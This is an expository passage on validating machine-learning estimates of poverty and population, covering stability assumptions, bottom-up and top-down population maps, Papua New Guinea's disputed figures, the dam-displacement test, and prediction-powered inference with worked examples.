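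Dell and Rambachan explain that when ground truth comes from another place or time, researchers have to assume either that places with the same estimate have the same expected wealth in both samples (outcome stability), or that places with the same wealth get the same estimates in both (measurement stability). The linear correction needs measurement stability. If the two samples have different poverty rates, both assumptions can hold only if wealth can be determined exactly from the estimates.

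Choosing the wrong assumption can lead to a large error. Suppose the poverty rate is 40% in the old sample and 60% in the new one, and the estimates account for half of the variation in who is poor. A researcher who wrongly assumes outcome stability will estimate the new rate as 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50%. One who wrongly assumes measurement stability, using a yes-or-no prediction of poverty, will estimate it as 40 + 20 ÷ 0.5 = 80%.

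Dell and Rambachan recommend starting from measurement stability when the outcome physically produces the signal, as when a burned field looks different from space. They would start from outcome stability for phone records, which only correlate with poverty. But they warn that a programme can change how the signal predicts the outcome. A linear correction is therefore harder to defend for estimates from phone records than for estimates from satellite images of things people have built or burned.

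After the programme, researchers can check directly by surveying some people who received aid and some who did not, then comparing the model's average error in the two groups. If the average errors differ, the estimated effect is wrong by that difference, which researchers can subtract. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the Togo study, reports that combining the predictions with outcomes surveyed after the payments gave effects similar to those from the survey alone.

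## Checking population estimates against independent counts

Researchers can test a poverty map on surveyed villages left out of the model's training data. But the most important figure from a population map is often the national total, and a country without a good census has no reliable total to test it against. Researchers then have to find a count of the same people made for another reason, such as handing out mosquito nets or paying compensation.

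### Spreading a total or building one up

IDinsight's *Estimating Populations* (2023), a review written for the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways of making these maps. A top-down map starts with a census total for each district and divides it among small squares of land, usually assigning more people to squares with buildings, roads or night lights. A bottom-up map starts with head counts from a sample of small areas. A model fitted to those counts then estimates the population everywhere else from buildings and other features.

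Suppose a census counts 10,000 people in a district, and software finds 1,500 buildings in its town and 500 in its forest. A simple top-down map puts 7,500 people in the town and 2,500 in the forest. If trees hid another 500 forest buildings, the right division would have been 6,000 and 4,000. The map then undercounts the forest by 1,500 people but still has the correct total for the district. If the census missed a fifth of the population, though, the total is wrong too, and better images won't fix it.

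Old censuses cause a similar problem because map makers have to project them forward. Nigeria's official projections apply a growth rate of about 3% a year to each state, while local areas grow by 1% to 10%, according to *Conclusions of the African Regional GIS Summit (2019)*. After ten years, a 3% projection would be 22% too high for the slowest-growing areas and only about half the true population of the fastest-growing ones.

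A bottom-up map doesn't need a census, but its total depends on a multiplication. In the simplest version:

population = structures found × people per structure

If the second number is 10% too high everywhere, so is the national total. Adding more villages to the map doesn't reduce the error, because it is the same in all of them.

The definition of a structure matters just as much. Suppose a sample village has 100 people, 20 houses, and 10 kitchens and storage huts. That makes 5 people per house but only 3.3 per structure. If software finds 3 million structures of all kinds across the country, multiplying by 3.3 gives a population estimate of about 10 million, while multiplying by 5 gives 15 million. Counting kitchens doesn't distort the estimate as long as the sample and the satellite count both include them.

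Hidden buildings can cause the same error. If the village has 30 structures but trees hide 10, it appears to have 5 people per structure. A model that applies this ratio to open country, where every structure is visible, will overestimate the population there by 50%.

Bottom-up population estimates usually come with a margin of error. *National population mapping from sparse survey data* (Leasure, Jochem and colleagues, 2020) estimated Nigeria's population at 180 million, with a 95% interval of 160 to 208 million. The interval was 11.8 to 16.1 million for Kano state and 2.7 to 11.0 million for Borno, which had no sample counts. These intervals show where the estimates are less certain, but they don't normally cover an error that affects every sample count, such as households exaggerating their size.

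### Four figures for Papua New Guinea

Papua New Guinea's 2011 census had a poor reputation, and Covid-19 delayed the next one. In 2021, WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, began work on a bottom-up population estimate for the government and the UN Population Fund (UNFPA). The work had Australian funding. In November 2022, UNFPA presented the method to planners and journalists.

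The following month, a newspaper published a leaked estimate of 17 million people, compared with the government's figure of 9.4 million. The National's *Leaked report of PNG population an assumption, says Marape* quotes the prime minister, James Marape, as saying that the statistical office put the population between 9 and 11 million. UNFPA's representative replied that the government was still reviewing the results. According to the leaked report, the higher figure would have lowered annual income per person from 7,110 kina to 3,896, so the government had a reason to dislike the estimate whether or not it was right.

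The Lowy Institute's *PNG needs census not more population estimates* checked the plausibility of a population of 17 million in 2022 against the 2000 census, the last one it considered credible, which counted 5.19 million people. Reaching 17 million would have required growth of about 5.5% a year, compared with the 3.1% that the 2011 census implied. *Estimating the population of Papua New Guinea in 2020* (Bourke and Allen, 2023) applied three past growth rates to the same 2000 count and got 8.8 to 9.6 million for mid-2020. Neither calculation is decisive, because if the 2000 census missed many people, every projection from it will be too low.

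In July 2023, the statistical office and UNFPA published a revised estimate of 11,781,559 for 2021. WorldPop's *Modelled Population Estimates for Papua New Guinea, version 1.0* (2023) explains how the researchers made it:

1. They took household counts from a campaign that distributed mosquito nets between 2019 and 2021, and from a 2021 listing of buildings in towns. Together these covered 16,903 of the country's 32,100 census units, which are small areas such as villages.
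2. They corrected the number of buildings in each unit. A model predicted it from features such as night lights, slope and distance to roads, along with the numbers in nearby units.
3. A second model estimated people per building, and they multiplied this by the corrected number of buildings.

The second step was necessary because satellites miss buildings under trees. In *Small area population estimation from health intervention campaign surveys*, Nnanatu, Bonnie and colleagues show a place on the Sepik river where the net campaign recorded 891 people, far more than the few visible buildings suggested. They report that the correction reduced relative bias by about 33% in Papua New Guinea.

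The published documents don't show why the estimate fell from 17 million. The correction for hidden buildings may be the reason, since ignoring them can make the total too high, as in the example above. UNFPA's presentation before the leak listed the same two main sources of counts as the final estimate, so a switch to different surveys probably doesn't explain the drop. In its release statement, WorldPop calls the July 2023 version the original release and doesn't mention 17 million. Without the earlier model, nobody outside the project can tell whether the researchers fixed an error, chose between several reasonable models, or responded to the government's objections.

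The revised figure also has weaknesses. The researchers tested the model with random cross-validation, which does little to detect errors that all the counts share. For example, a family that expects nets in proportion to its size has a reason to exaggerate how many people it has. The net campaign and the town listing both counted households in 524 units. Their counts differed, but neither was consistently higher, so the researchers averaged them. WorldPop warns that systematic biases most likely remain.

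According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Mapping the Unseen*, census officials objected to the whole approach, arguing that house-like structures outside dense towns don't reliably indicate the number of households. This would be a serious problem for a model that multiplied the number of structures by a fixed household size. It matters less for a model that learned the number of people per building from rural counts, unless people in the uncounted villages use their buildings differently.

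### Comparing the model with the 2024 census

The census finally took place in 2024 and counted 10,185,363 people. The model's total is 16% higher, but it is for 2021, about three years earlier, so it should be compared with the census total projected back to that year. The table makes this comparison using the growth rates in the PNG National Statistical Office's *2024 National Population Census Final Figures* (2025). The model's regional totals are from the same office's *National Population Estimate 2021*. Populations are in millions.

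| Region | Model, 2021 | Census, 2024 | Census taken back to 2021 | Model higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | 4.57 | 3.63 | 3.43 | 33% |
| Islands | 1.76 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 28% |
| Momase | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.52 | 21% |
| Southern | 2.41 | 2.32 | 2.09 | 15% |
| Whole country | 11.78 | 10.19 | 9.43 | 25% |

These growth rates depend on the 2011 census. If that census missed more people than the 2024 one did, real growth was slower and the gaps are smaller than those in the table.

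UNFPA's *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025) accepted the census total in December 2025, although others had already criticised the count. The census was supposed to finish in July 2024 but ran until late October, which gave people time to move and be missed or counted twice. Officials had also cut the questionnaire to six basic questions. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025) reports that an academic, Michael Kabuni, thought the census failed to meet UN standards. The short questionnaire makes the census much less useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that the total is wrong and may even have made counting easier. More importantly, the official booklet says all provinces were "successfully counted" but doesn't estimate how many people the census missed.

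Even so, the census makes 17 million very unlikely. If the population was 17 million in 2022 and had not grown since, the census would have missed 40% of it. The revised estimate is much harder to reject. At 2.6% growth a year, 11.78 million people in 2021 would have become about 12.7 million by 2024, so the census would have missed 20%. That is plausible, since South Africa's 2022 census may have missed even more.

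The true population is therefore probably nearer to 10 or 12 million than to 17 million, but the two totals can't show which of them is closer. Averaging the two totals would be a mistake, because the census and the model could both be too low. It would be more useful to recount a random sample of census units, including plenty in the Highlands, where the gap is largest. If interviewers found about 33% more people there than the census did, the model would look right about the region, but if they found about the same number, the model's estimate would look much too high.

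### Counts of people moved for dams

Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, found an independent record that covers many countries. When a new dam floods a valley, the authorities have to move the people who live there, and many report the number to an international register. These counts don't come from a census, and they should be fairly precise because dam companies compensate the people affected, as Láng-Ritter explains in Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study*. But compensation could also encourage people to falsely claim to live in the valley, and dam authorities may want to report a low number to play down the harm.

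The researchers used 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, and compared each with population maps in four steps:

1. Choose a map from five to nine years before the dam's completion, to show the valley before people left. For the Na Hang dam in Vietnam, completed in 2008, this meant the map for 2000.
2. Add up the people whom the map places inside the reservoir's outline.
3. Multiply by 1.23, because the outlines, mostly drawn from satellite images, were on average 18.8% smaller than the reported reservoirs.
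4. Add up the results for all reservoirs and compare them with the total number of people moved.

The score is:

bias = (total on the map − total reported) ÷ total reported

About 4,000 people had to leave the Na Hang reservoir area. If a map had shown 1,500 people inside the reservoir's outline, the adjusted figure would be 1,845 and the bias would be −54%.

| Map | Years tested | Bias |
|---|---|---|
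| WorldPop | 2000–2010 | −53% |
| GWP | 2000–2010 | −65% |
| GRUMP | 1990–2000 | −67% |
| LandScan | 2000–2010 | −68% |
| GHS-POP | 1975–2010 | −84% |

All five maps are mainly top-down. They cover different years, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Only 63 of the 307 reservoirs fall in 2000 or later, so the results for WorldPop, GWP and LandScan rest on a much smaller sample. GHS-POP still did worst when the researchers compared all five maps on the same 33 reservoirs for 2000. WorldPop's bias shrank from about −80% for 2000 to −32% for 2010, and the test doesn't cover maps for years after 2010.

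### Whether the dams show a global undercount

Láng-Ritter and colleagues wrote that even the most accurate map underestimates the rural population by half. In *Billions uncounted?* (2026), Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues object that 1 to 2.6 billion people would then be missing from world totals. The number missing would be even higher, because the bias is a share of the true population. If the World Bank's 2010 rural population figure of 3.24 billion were 47% of the true population, that population would be 6.9 billion. An undercount that large is hard to believe, so the dam results must be at least partly due to something other than undercounting.

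Koebe and colleagues think much of the gap between population maps and independent counts comes from maps putting rural people in the wrong place. Top-down maps often assign a small hamlet's residents to the nearest large settlement, where buildings are easier to detect. The map then shows too few people around the hamlet, but the district's total is unaffected.

The way dams were selected for the sample could make the maps' undercount look worse than it is. Only 4% of the dams in the register had a figure for people moved. If dams that displaced nobody mostly have no figure, the test includes valleys where people lived and leaves out most of the empty ones. Suppose one valley has 100 people, another has none, and a map gives 50 to each. The map's total is right, but a test on the first valley alone finds a bias of −50%.

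Testing the maps on inhabited valleys may also explain part of the ranking, because it favours maps that spread people widely. The researchers used a version of WorldPop's map that places some people on land with no detected buildings, so almost every valley gets at least a few. GHS-POP places people only where satellites detect buildings, so it can miss a hamlet entirely. *Measuring the accuracy of gridded human population density surfaces* (Fries and colleagues, 2021) compared several maps with a full count of people on Bioko Island, Equatorial Guinea, made for a mosquito-net campaign. According to IDinsight, the same version of WorldPop's map did poorly everywhere on the island because it placed people in empty forest. A map by Meta did best overall.

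Some of the gap could also arise because people moved away before the maps were made. Germany's Brombachsee reservoir took almost 30 years to complete, and the authorities bought the settlements early on, so a map from a few years before completion would be right to show nobody there. Láng-Ritter and colleagues repeated their test with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion and say that the results held up, which suggests that most of the gap has another cause.

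Koebe and colleagues also note that land near rivers may not represent the countryside as a whole. Of the 307 reservoirs, 203 are in China. Excluding the Chinese reservoirs gave a similar result overall, but it changed GRUMP's bias from −67% to −12% and WorldPop's from −53% to −71%. It would therefore be unwise to use the ranking to choose a map for another country. Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is not statistically representative of the world's rural population.

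In a 2026 reply to the study, Uhl, Thomson, Andrew Tatem of WorldPop and colleagues also reject the idea of a systematic rural undercount. According to WorldPop's summary, *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation*, they argue that source data and mapping have improved greatly and that current rural estimates are sound enough for decision-making. The dam test can't contradict this claim about current maps, because its newest maps are for 2010. But the improvement doesn't show that the censuses behind the maps are complete. Tatem and Thomson themselves warned in 2025, with Espey, that censuses were missing large numbers of people.

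The dam study is therefore good evidence that older maps were unreliable for individual valleys, which matters to anyone planning for a flood or a new clinic, but it is weak evidence that billions of people are missing. To tell whether the maps omitted people or put them in the wrong place, a checker could compare the maps with independent counts for whole districts as well as single valleys. Placement errors should mostly cancel out over a larger area, but omissions would not.

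### Comparing maps in northern Nigeria

Aid groups often need population figures for a few Nigerian states, but the country's last census was in 2006. GiveWell's *Atlas AI* (2026), which describes a $350,000 grant for better estimates, mentions differences of more than 30% between aid organisations' figures and other sources in Nigeria, Congo and Cameroon. An error of this size matters when a programme calculates how many children it reached by multiplying the share reached by the number living in the area.

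IDinsight compared estimates of the number of children aged 3 to 59 months in Zamfara state. The table shows three of the state's 14 local areas and the total.

| Area | Meta (top-down) | WorldPop (top-down) | WorldPop (bottom-up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gusau | 97,219 | 98,087 | 160,696 |
| Maru | 75,654 | 77,318 | 116,760 |
| Maradun | 74,893 | 72,737 | 52,284 |
| Whole state | 901,303 | 891,025 | 1,016,240 |

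The two top-down maps differ by only about 1% for the whole state, but both depend on census figures, so they would agree even if the census was wrong. The bottom-up estimate is 64% higher than WorldPop's own top-down map in Gusau and 28% lower in Maradun. WorldPop's researchers told IDinsight that the bottom-up figures were the most reliable for Nigeria. They know the data well, but they also made the model, and the table contains no independent count to check the estimates against.

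If Meta and WorldPop gave different populations for Bauchi, another northern state, a checker might turn to the state's mosquito-net campaign. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Bauchi State, 2026, Nigeria* lists 4,876,700 nets for about 8.8 million people, with distribution planned for September and October 2026. Net campaigns commonly plan for one net per 1.8 people, and 4,876,700 × 1.8 is 8.78 million. The 8.8 million therefore looks like the population estimate that planners used to order the nets, so the number of nets doesn't independently confirm it. That estimate may also come from the same census projections as the maps. Door-to-door counts made during the campaign would be much better evidence.

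Even those counts would be a weak check on some maps. WorldPop's *Modelled gridded population estimates for Nigeria 2025 (version 3.0)* (2025) used head counts from the national malaria programme in 2022 and 2023. Comparing that map with the same counts would only show how well the model fits its training data. A new campaign would provide new counts, but if families exaggerate their size in every campaign, both the map and the new counts will be too high. Meta's map uses census data instead, so the malaria programme's counts are a fairer test of it.

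### How to find and judge an independent record

The best place to start is with people who had to count a population to do some other job. Vaccination teams, schools, refugee camps and voter registration offices all keep such records, though some cover only one age group. Before relying on a record, a checker should do the following:

1. Find the original count. A planned number of nets, vaccines or ballots may just be an old population estimate in another form.
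2. List everything that went into the map, and check whether it includes the record or an earlier version of it. Look for shared ancestors too, such as the census behind both top-down maps of Zamfara.
3. Find out who gains from a high or low number. In northern Nigeria in 2013 and 2014, administrative figures were often much higher than both census projections and estimates from satellite images.
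4. Match the boundaries, date and definition of a resident. A census that counts people where they slept will differ from a list of the people who usually live there.
5. Ask how places got into the record. If it includes only places where someone found people, it will make many maps look too low.

Independence also matters when a census office estimates how many people it missed. It usually sends interviewers back to a sample of areas and matches the names they collect with the census. If being in the census makes a person neither more nor less likely to be in the follow-up survey, then:

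true population = people in the census × people in the survey ÷ people in both

Suppose the census lists 800 people in an area, the survey lists 750, and 600 are on both lists. The census found 600 of the survey's 750 people, or 80%, so its 800 people should be about 80% of the population. That makes the total 1,000. But if another 200 people live in remote hamlets that neither team reached, the real total is 1,200. This calculation still gives 1,000, and comparing the two lists would not reveal the missing 200.

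## Correcting estimates with a small sample of true measurements

Researchers can correct a poverty map's national figure by surveying a random sample of villages, working out how wrong the model's estimates are there on average, and adjusting the figure by that amount. A census office does much the same when it sends interviewers back to a few random areas and uses their careful measurements to correct a large number of cheap ones.

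Correcting a model's estimates requires a validation sample, which is a random sample from the population of interest with both the model's estimate and the ground truth for each member. The villages that mapmakers hold out for testing don't always qualify. Villages from a 2015 survey, for example, can't serve as a validation sample for poverty in 2026, even if surveyors chose them at random.

### Prediction-powered inference

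Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. To estimate an average, such as the share of villages that are poor, researchers do the following:

1. Run the model on every place and average its estimates.
2. Draw a random sample of places and measure the truth there.
3. Subtract the estimate from the truth for each sampled place, average the differences, and add the result to the average from step 1.
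4. Calculate the margin of error.

The formulas are:

corrected average = average estimate for all places + average of (truth − estimate) in the validation sample

standard error = √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the estimates ÷ N)

Here n is the number of places in the validation sample and N is the number of places the model covers. The standard error is the typical size of the error caused by random sampling. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

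Suppose a model classifies 30% of a country's 100,000 villages as poor. Interviewers visit 400 of them at random and find that 144, or 36%, are poor. The model had flagged 124 of these 400 villages, or 31%. It missed 48 poor villages (12% of the sample) and wrongly flagged 28 others (7%), so its poverty rate for the sample is 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to the model's national rate of 30% gives a corrected estimate of 35%.

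To find the standard error, we count each missed village as an error of 1, each wrongly flagged village as −1 and the rest as 0. The variance of these errors is 0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.1875. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The other term in the formula, 0.21 ÷ 100,000, is too small to matter. The survey alone would give 36%, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 400), or 2.4 points. Interviews alone would have to cover about 490 villages, roughly 23% more than the 400 surveyed, to match the corrected estimate's precision.

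Someone who used the map alone would report 30%, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points. The estimate would look far more precise than the corrected one, but the margin would leave out the model's errors. In every application that Angelopoulos and colleagues tried, confidence intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

One of those applications estimated the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015. The researchers had reliable labels for 1,596 plots of land, mostly from field visits, along with predictions based on satellite images. In each of 100 trials, they kept a random selection of the labels and hid the rest. They needed 35 labels to establish that the forest had shrunk, but only 21 when they also used the predictions. Across six applications, ranging from galaxies to health insurance, the predictions reduced the number of labels needed by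 15% to 60%.

The basic formula is much older than machine learning. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator and were already generalising it in the 1970s. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) trace the broader idea to two other fields. Economists who study measurement error, such as Bound and Krueger in 1991, have long used small validation samples to find out how wrong a larger dataset is. Statisticians who study missing data treat the unsurveyed villages' true values as missing and use the model to fill them in. The 2023 paper contributed simple procedures that require no assumptions about how the model works and that apply to medians and regression coefficients as well as averages.

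### Why a bad model costs precision but not validity

The model's average estimate in a random sample equals its average for the whole country, apart from chance. The formula adds the model's national average and subtracts its sample average, so the two cancel out and leave the true average.

Even if the model is useless and flags 30% of villages at random, the corrected rate will still be right on average. But its standard error will be 3.3 points, worse than the 2.4 points from the survey alone, because the random flags add noise. A model that underestimates every village's wealth by the same amount does no harm, since the correction removes the whole error. The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how much the model's errors vary, not on how large they are on average.

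Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, found a way to avoid doing worse than the survey. They give the model a weight, λ:

corrected average = survey average + λ × (average estimate for all places − average estimate in the validation sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight for an average is:

λ = covariance of truth and estimates ÷ ((1 + n/N) × variance of the estimates)

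In the example, 24% of the sampled villages are both poor and flagged, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.36 × 0.31 = 0.128. The variance of the estimates is about 0.21, which makes λ about 0.6. The sample contains slightly too many flagged villages (31% instead of 30%), so its 36% poverty rate is probably slightly too high. But a flag is only a rough sign of poverty, so the correction subtracts 0.6 points instead of a full point. The new estimate is 35.4%, with a standard error just under 2.0 points. With the same model and interviews, the correction now improves precision as much as 50% more surveys would, instead of 23%.

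When the model covers far more places than the survey, the value of the weighted method depends almost entirely on the correlation r between estimates and truth:

effective sample size ≈ n ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r² is 0.33, so 400 interviews combined with the model's estimates give the same precision as 600 interviews alone. With an r² of 0.70, close to what Yeh and colleagues achieved for African villages, they would match about 1,330. With a correlation of 0.20 (an r² of 0.04), the figure for phone-based estimates of wealth in rural Afghanistan, they would match only 417.

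Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) combines predictions and labels using decision trees. With 800 labels from the Amazon data, its confidence intervals were 9% narrower than those of the weighted method, equivalent to having about a fifth more labels.

### What the validation sample has to be like

Researchers can give villages different chances of selection, but they must know each village's chance, and none can be zero. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 villages are near a road and 20,000 are remote. Interviewers visit 320 villages near roads and 200 remote ones. They find that the model's poverty rate is 2 points too low near roads and 17 points too low in remote areas. A simple average over all 520 visits would give a correction of 7.8 points, because remote villages are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting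 each group by its share of the country's villages gives the right correction, 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 17 = 5 points. If interviewers never go to the remote villages, they will find a correction of 2 points and can't tell from their data that it is 3 points too small.

Researchers also have to keep the validation sample out of the model's training. A model that has memorised the 400 villages will make almost no errors there, so the correction will be close to zero even if the model is badly wrong elsewhere. But setting labels aside leaves fewer for training, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a solution similar to cross-validation. Researchers divide the labels into groups, train a separate model without each group, and use the omitted group to measure that model's errors. Every label then helps with both training and correction.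 This method gave more precise results than splitting the labels once, and its confidence intervals usually varied less.

Any systematic errors in the survey also carry over into the corrected estimate, and the confidence interval won't reflect them. Dell and Rambachan recommend spending the money on a fairly small sample of the highest possible quality. They say that for a yes-or-no measure, a couple of hundred good labels are often enough if the model is reasonably accurate.

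Even a perfect validation sample corrects only averages. In the example, the government learns that about 35% of villages are poor, but its map still marks only 30% as poor, and the survey can't show which unvisited villages the model missed. The national correction may also be wrong for any one province. If the country has 20 provinces of equal size, each will have about 20 sampled villages, and a correction based on those alone would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points.

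### When the only true measurements come from elsewhere

Researchers often cannot survey the places they want to study, because the region is too dangerous to visit or the year in question has passed. They may still have ground truth from another region or an earlier year, as in the corrections by Pettersson and colleagues, but errors measured in one place may not apply in another.

Suppose surveyors have visited 1,000 villages in an old region, with these results:

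| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Not poor | 63 | 637 | 700 |

In a new region without ground truth, the model flags 44.5% of villages. To turn this into a poverty rate, researchers have to assume that something about the model stays the same. Dell and Rambachan's two stability assumptions lead to different rates.

Under **outcome stability** (same score, same truth), the poverty rates of the old region's flagged and unflagged villages, 79.2% and 8.6%, also hold in the new region. Its overall poverty rate is then:

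44.5% × 0.792 + 55.5% × 0.086 = 40%

Under **measurement stability** (same truth, same score), the model still flags 80% of poor villages and 9% of the others. A poverty rate of zero would then lead to 9% of villages being flagged, and a rate of 100% would lead to 80%. The actual 44.5% is exactly halfway between them:

poverty rate = (44.5 − 9) ÷ (80 − 9) = 50%

Researchers could instead reuse the correction from prediction-powered inference, but this is right only if the model's average error is the same in both regions. The model flagged 30.3% of the old region's villages when 30% were poor, so the correction is −0.3 points and the new region's rate would be 44.2%. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) shows that reusing a correction from another sample can also bias the estimated effect of a programme, for example if people in one of the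 two samples were better off to begin with.

### Why both assumptions rarely hold

Both assumptions can hold only if the two regions have the same poverty rate or the score is perfect. Dell and Rambachan derive this from Bayes' rule, which for villages with a given score can be written as:

odds of being poor = odds in the whole region × (share of poor villages with this score ÷ share of other villages with this score)

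In the old region, there are 3 poor villages for every 7 that are not poor. A poor village is 0.80 ÷ 0.09 = 8.9 times as likely to be flagged as one that is not poor. The odds that a flagged village is poor are therefore 3/7 × 8.9, or 3.8 to 1, which matches the 240 poor and 63 non-poor flagged villages in the table.

Now suppose measurement stability holds and half of the new region's villages are poor. The ratio in brackets is still 8.9, but the regional odds are now 1 to 1, so the odds that a flagged village is poor rise to 8.9 to 1. A flagged village in the new region has a 90% chance of being poor, compared with 79% in the old region, so outcome stability fails.

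The same reasoning applies to any imperfect score. If the odds on the left and the ratio in brackets are each the same in two regions, the regional odds must be the same too. A perfect score is an exception because the odds on the left are zero or infinite however poor the region is. Research on fairness in algorithms has found the same result for groups of people. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score can't have the same error rates in both groups and also indicate the same chance of reoffending in both.

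### The cost of choosing the wrong assumption

The size of the error depends on how good the score is. Dell and Rambachan measure this by κ, the share of the variation in the truth that the score accounts for in the old sample. They call it the score's reliability, which is different from the reliability of survey labels. For a yes-or-no score it is the squared correlation with the truth, which is 0.50 for the villages in the table. Wrongly assuming outcome stability gives:

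estimated rate = old rate + κ × (true new rate − old rate)

Wrongly assuming measurement stability with a yes-or-no score gives:

estimated rate = old rate + (true new rate − old rate) ÷ κ

Wrongly assuming outcome stability makes the new region look too much like the old one, while wrongly assuming measurement stability exaggerates the difference between them. If the old rate is 30%, the true new rate is 50% and the reliability is 0.5, the first mistake gives an estimate of 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40%, and the second gives 30 + 20 ÷ 0.5 = 70%.

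The 70% comes from a different situation from the one above. If half the villages are poor and outcome stability is what holds, the model flags 58.6% of villages instead of 44.5%, and (58.6 − 9) ÷ (80 − 9) is about 70%.

The two mistakes cause smaller errors when the score is more reliable. With a reliability of 0.9, they would give 48% and 52%. With a reliability of 0.25, they would give 35% and 110%. Researchers would notice that 110% is impossible, but they might accept 35% because it is plausible.

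Even very accurate models can lead to large errors. The lecture describes simulated conservation experiments based on forest data from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Brazil and Indonesia. The models ranked forested and unforested land almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.979, but methods that did not assume measurement stability still gave severely biased estimates of the programmes' effects. Because the researchers constructed the data to satisfy measurement stability, the simulations show how badly a wrong assumption can bias estimates, but not which assumption is right for real forests.

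### How the direction of causation guides the choice

Dell and Rambachan advise starting from measurement stability for burned fields and outcome stability for phone records, based on what causes what in each case. A burned field should reflect light in much the same way in two neighbouring districts, even if farmers in one burn far more often. The main threats to measurement stability are technical, such as a new satellite sensor, a different season or an updated model.

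Phone records are a disputed case. Rambachan and colleagues treat phone activity as a result of poverty, which would make measurement stability the natural choice. The Rwandan habit of "flashing" wealthier friends shows that poverty does affect phone use, but causation may also run the other way, since a trader may earn more because of a wide network of contacts. It would be safest to calculate the result under both assumptions and report the range.

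Even for satellite images, the direction of causation doesn't guarantee measurement stability. Wealth lets a family buy a metal roof, but if metal roofs are common among the poor too in the new region, the model will miss a larger share of the poor there, so measurement stability will fail.

The assumption of measurement stability has worked in a test on real data. An automated underwater instrument at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution photographs particles in seawater, and a model sorts the images into plankton and other organic matter. The share of plankton changed between 2013 and 2014. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated the model's error rates from about 421,000 labelled images from 2013 and used them to correct the count for 2014. People had also labelled the 2014 images by hand, and the corrected confidence interval contained the true count from those labels, while the uncorrected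 interval did not. This was a favourable test because plankton should look much the same from one year to the next.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the assumption to an experiment in India that offered farmers payments for not burning crop residue. Inspectors made random visits to fields but couldn't time them to the short period when farmers clear their land. A field with no sign of burning might have been burned at some other time. The visits therefore could not directly measure how much the payments had reduced burning, but they could show how burned and unburned fields look from space.

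If measurement stability holds, the offer of payment reduced burning by about 14 percentage points. The usual method, which predicts burning from the images and then compares the two groups' averages, gave 7.5 points. About half of the papers in leading economics journals that used satellite or similar data as outcomes between 2015 and 2024 used this method, which implicitly assumes outcome stability. The 14-point estimate has a standard error of 7.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 30 points. The difference between the methods matches the theory, but the data are too imprecise to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

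The same researchers also reanalysed an Indian experiment with biometric payment cards that had survey outcomes. Their estimates came close to those from the full survey. However, none of the effects was clearly different from zero, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the method would measure a large effect.

### What researchers can test

Measurement stability has consequences that researchers can check without any ground truth from the new region. If poor villages and other villages each get the same spread of scores as before, then the new region's scores must be some mixture of those two spreads. Suppose the model gives each village a low, medium or high wealth score, and the old region had these results:

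| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor villages | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Other villages | 10% | 30% | 60% |

Any mixture of the two rows has 30% of villages with a medium score. If the new region has 35% low, 30% medium and 35% high, a poverty rate of 50% explains the scores exactly. If it has 50% medium, no poverty rate can explain them, and measurement stability must be false. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the error rates could change and still produce scores that fit a mixture. With only a yes-or-no flag, the test rules out very little. In the earlier example, the new region would pass with any flag rate between 9% and 80%.

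In an experiment, researchers can also summarise the same images in two ways and estimate the effect from each. If measurement stability holds and the programme affects the images only by changing the outcome, the two estimates should differ only by chance. In the crop-burning study they were about 14 and 19 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the estimates were so imprecise that the test could have missed a serious problem.

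Researchers can't test outcome stability this way, because it concerns how often villages with a given score are truly poor, which is unknown in the new region. They can still report how much the answer would change if either assumption were somewhat wrong. In the village example, the estimated poverty rate under measurement stability is 50% if the model flags 80% of poor villages in the new region. If it flags 70%, the estimate is 58%, and if it flags 90%, the estimate is 44%. For the true rate to be below 40%, the model would have to flag more than about 98% of poor villages, assuming that it still wrongly flags 9% of the others. A government that only needs to know whether poverty exceeds 40% could therefore be fairly confident that it does, even if the 80% figure is quite inaccurate.

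A few surveys in the new region would help much more. Even if interviewers can reach only villages near roads, researchers can compare the model's error rates there with those in the old region. If measurement stability holds, Rambachan and colleagues' method can also use these surveys in the estimate itself, even though the villages aren't a random sample. But if the model makes different errors in remote villages, surveys near roads won't detect them.

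## Deciding which estimates to use and which places to survey

An aid programme has to decide about each village, so it needs more than a corrected national poverty rate. It can usually afford to survey only some villages, but if it knows how far off each village's estimate could plausibly be, it can act on the clear cases and survey the rest.

### Setting an error margin from held-out errors

Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on held-out data into an error margin for new estimates. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the general method. For wealth estimates, the simplest version has four steps:

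1. Choose the coverage, which is the share of intervals that should contain the true value.
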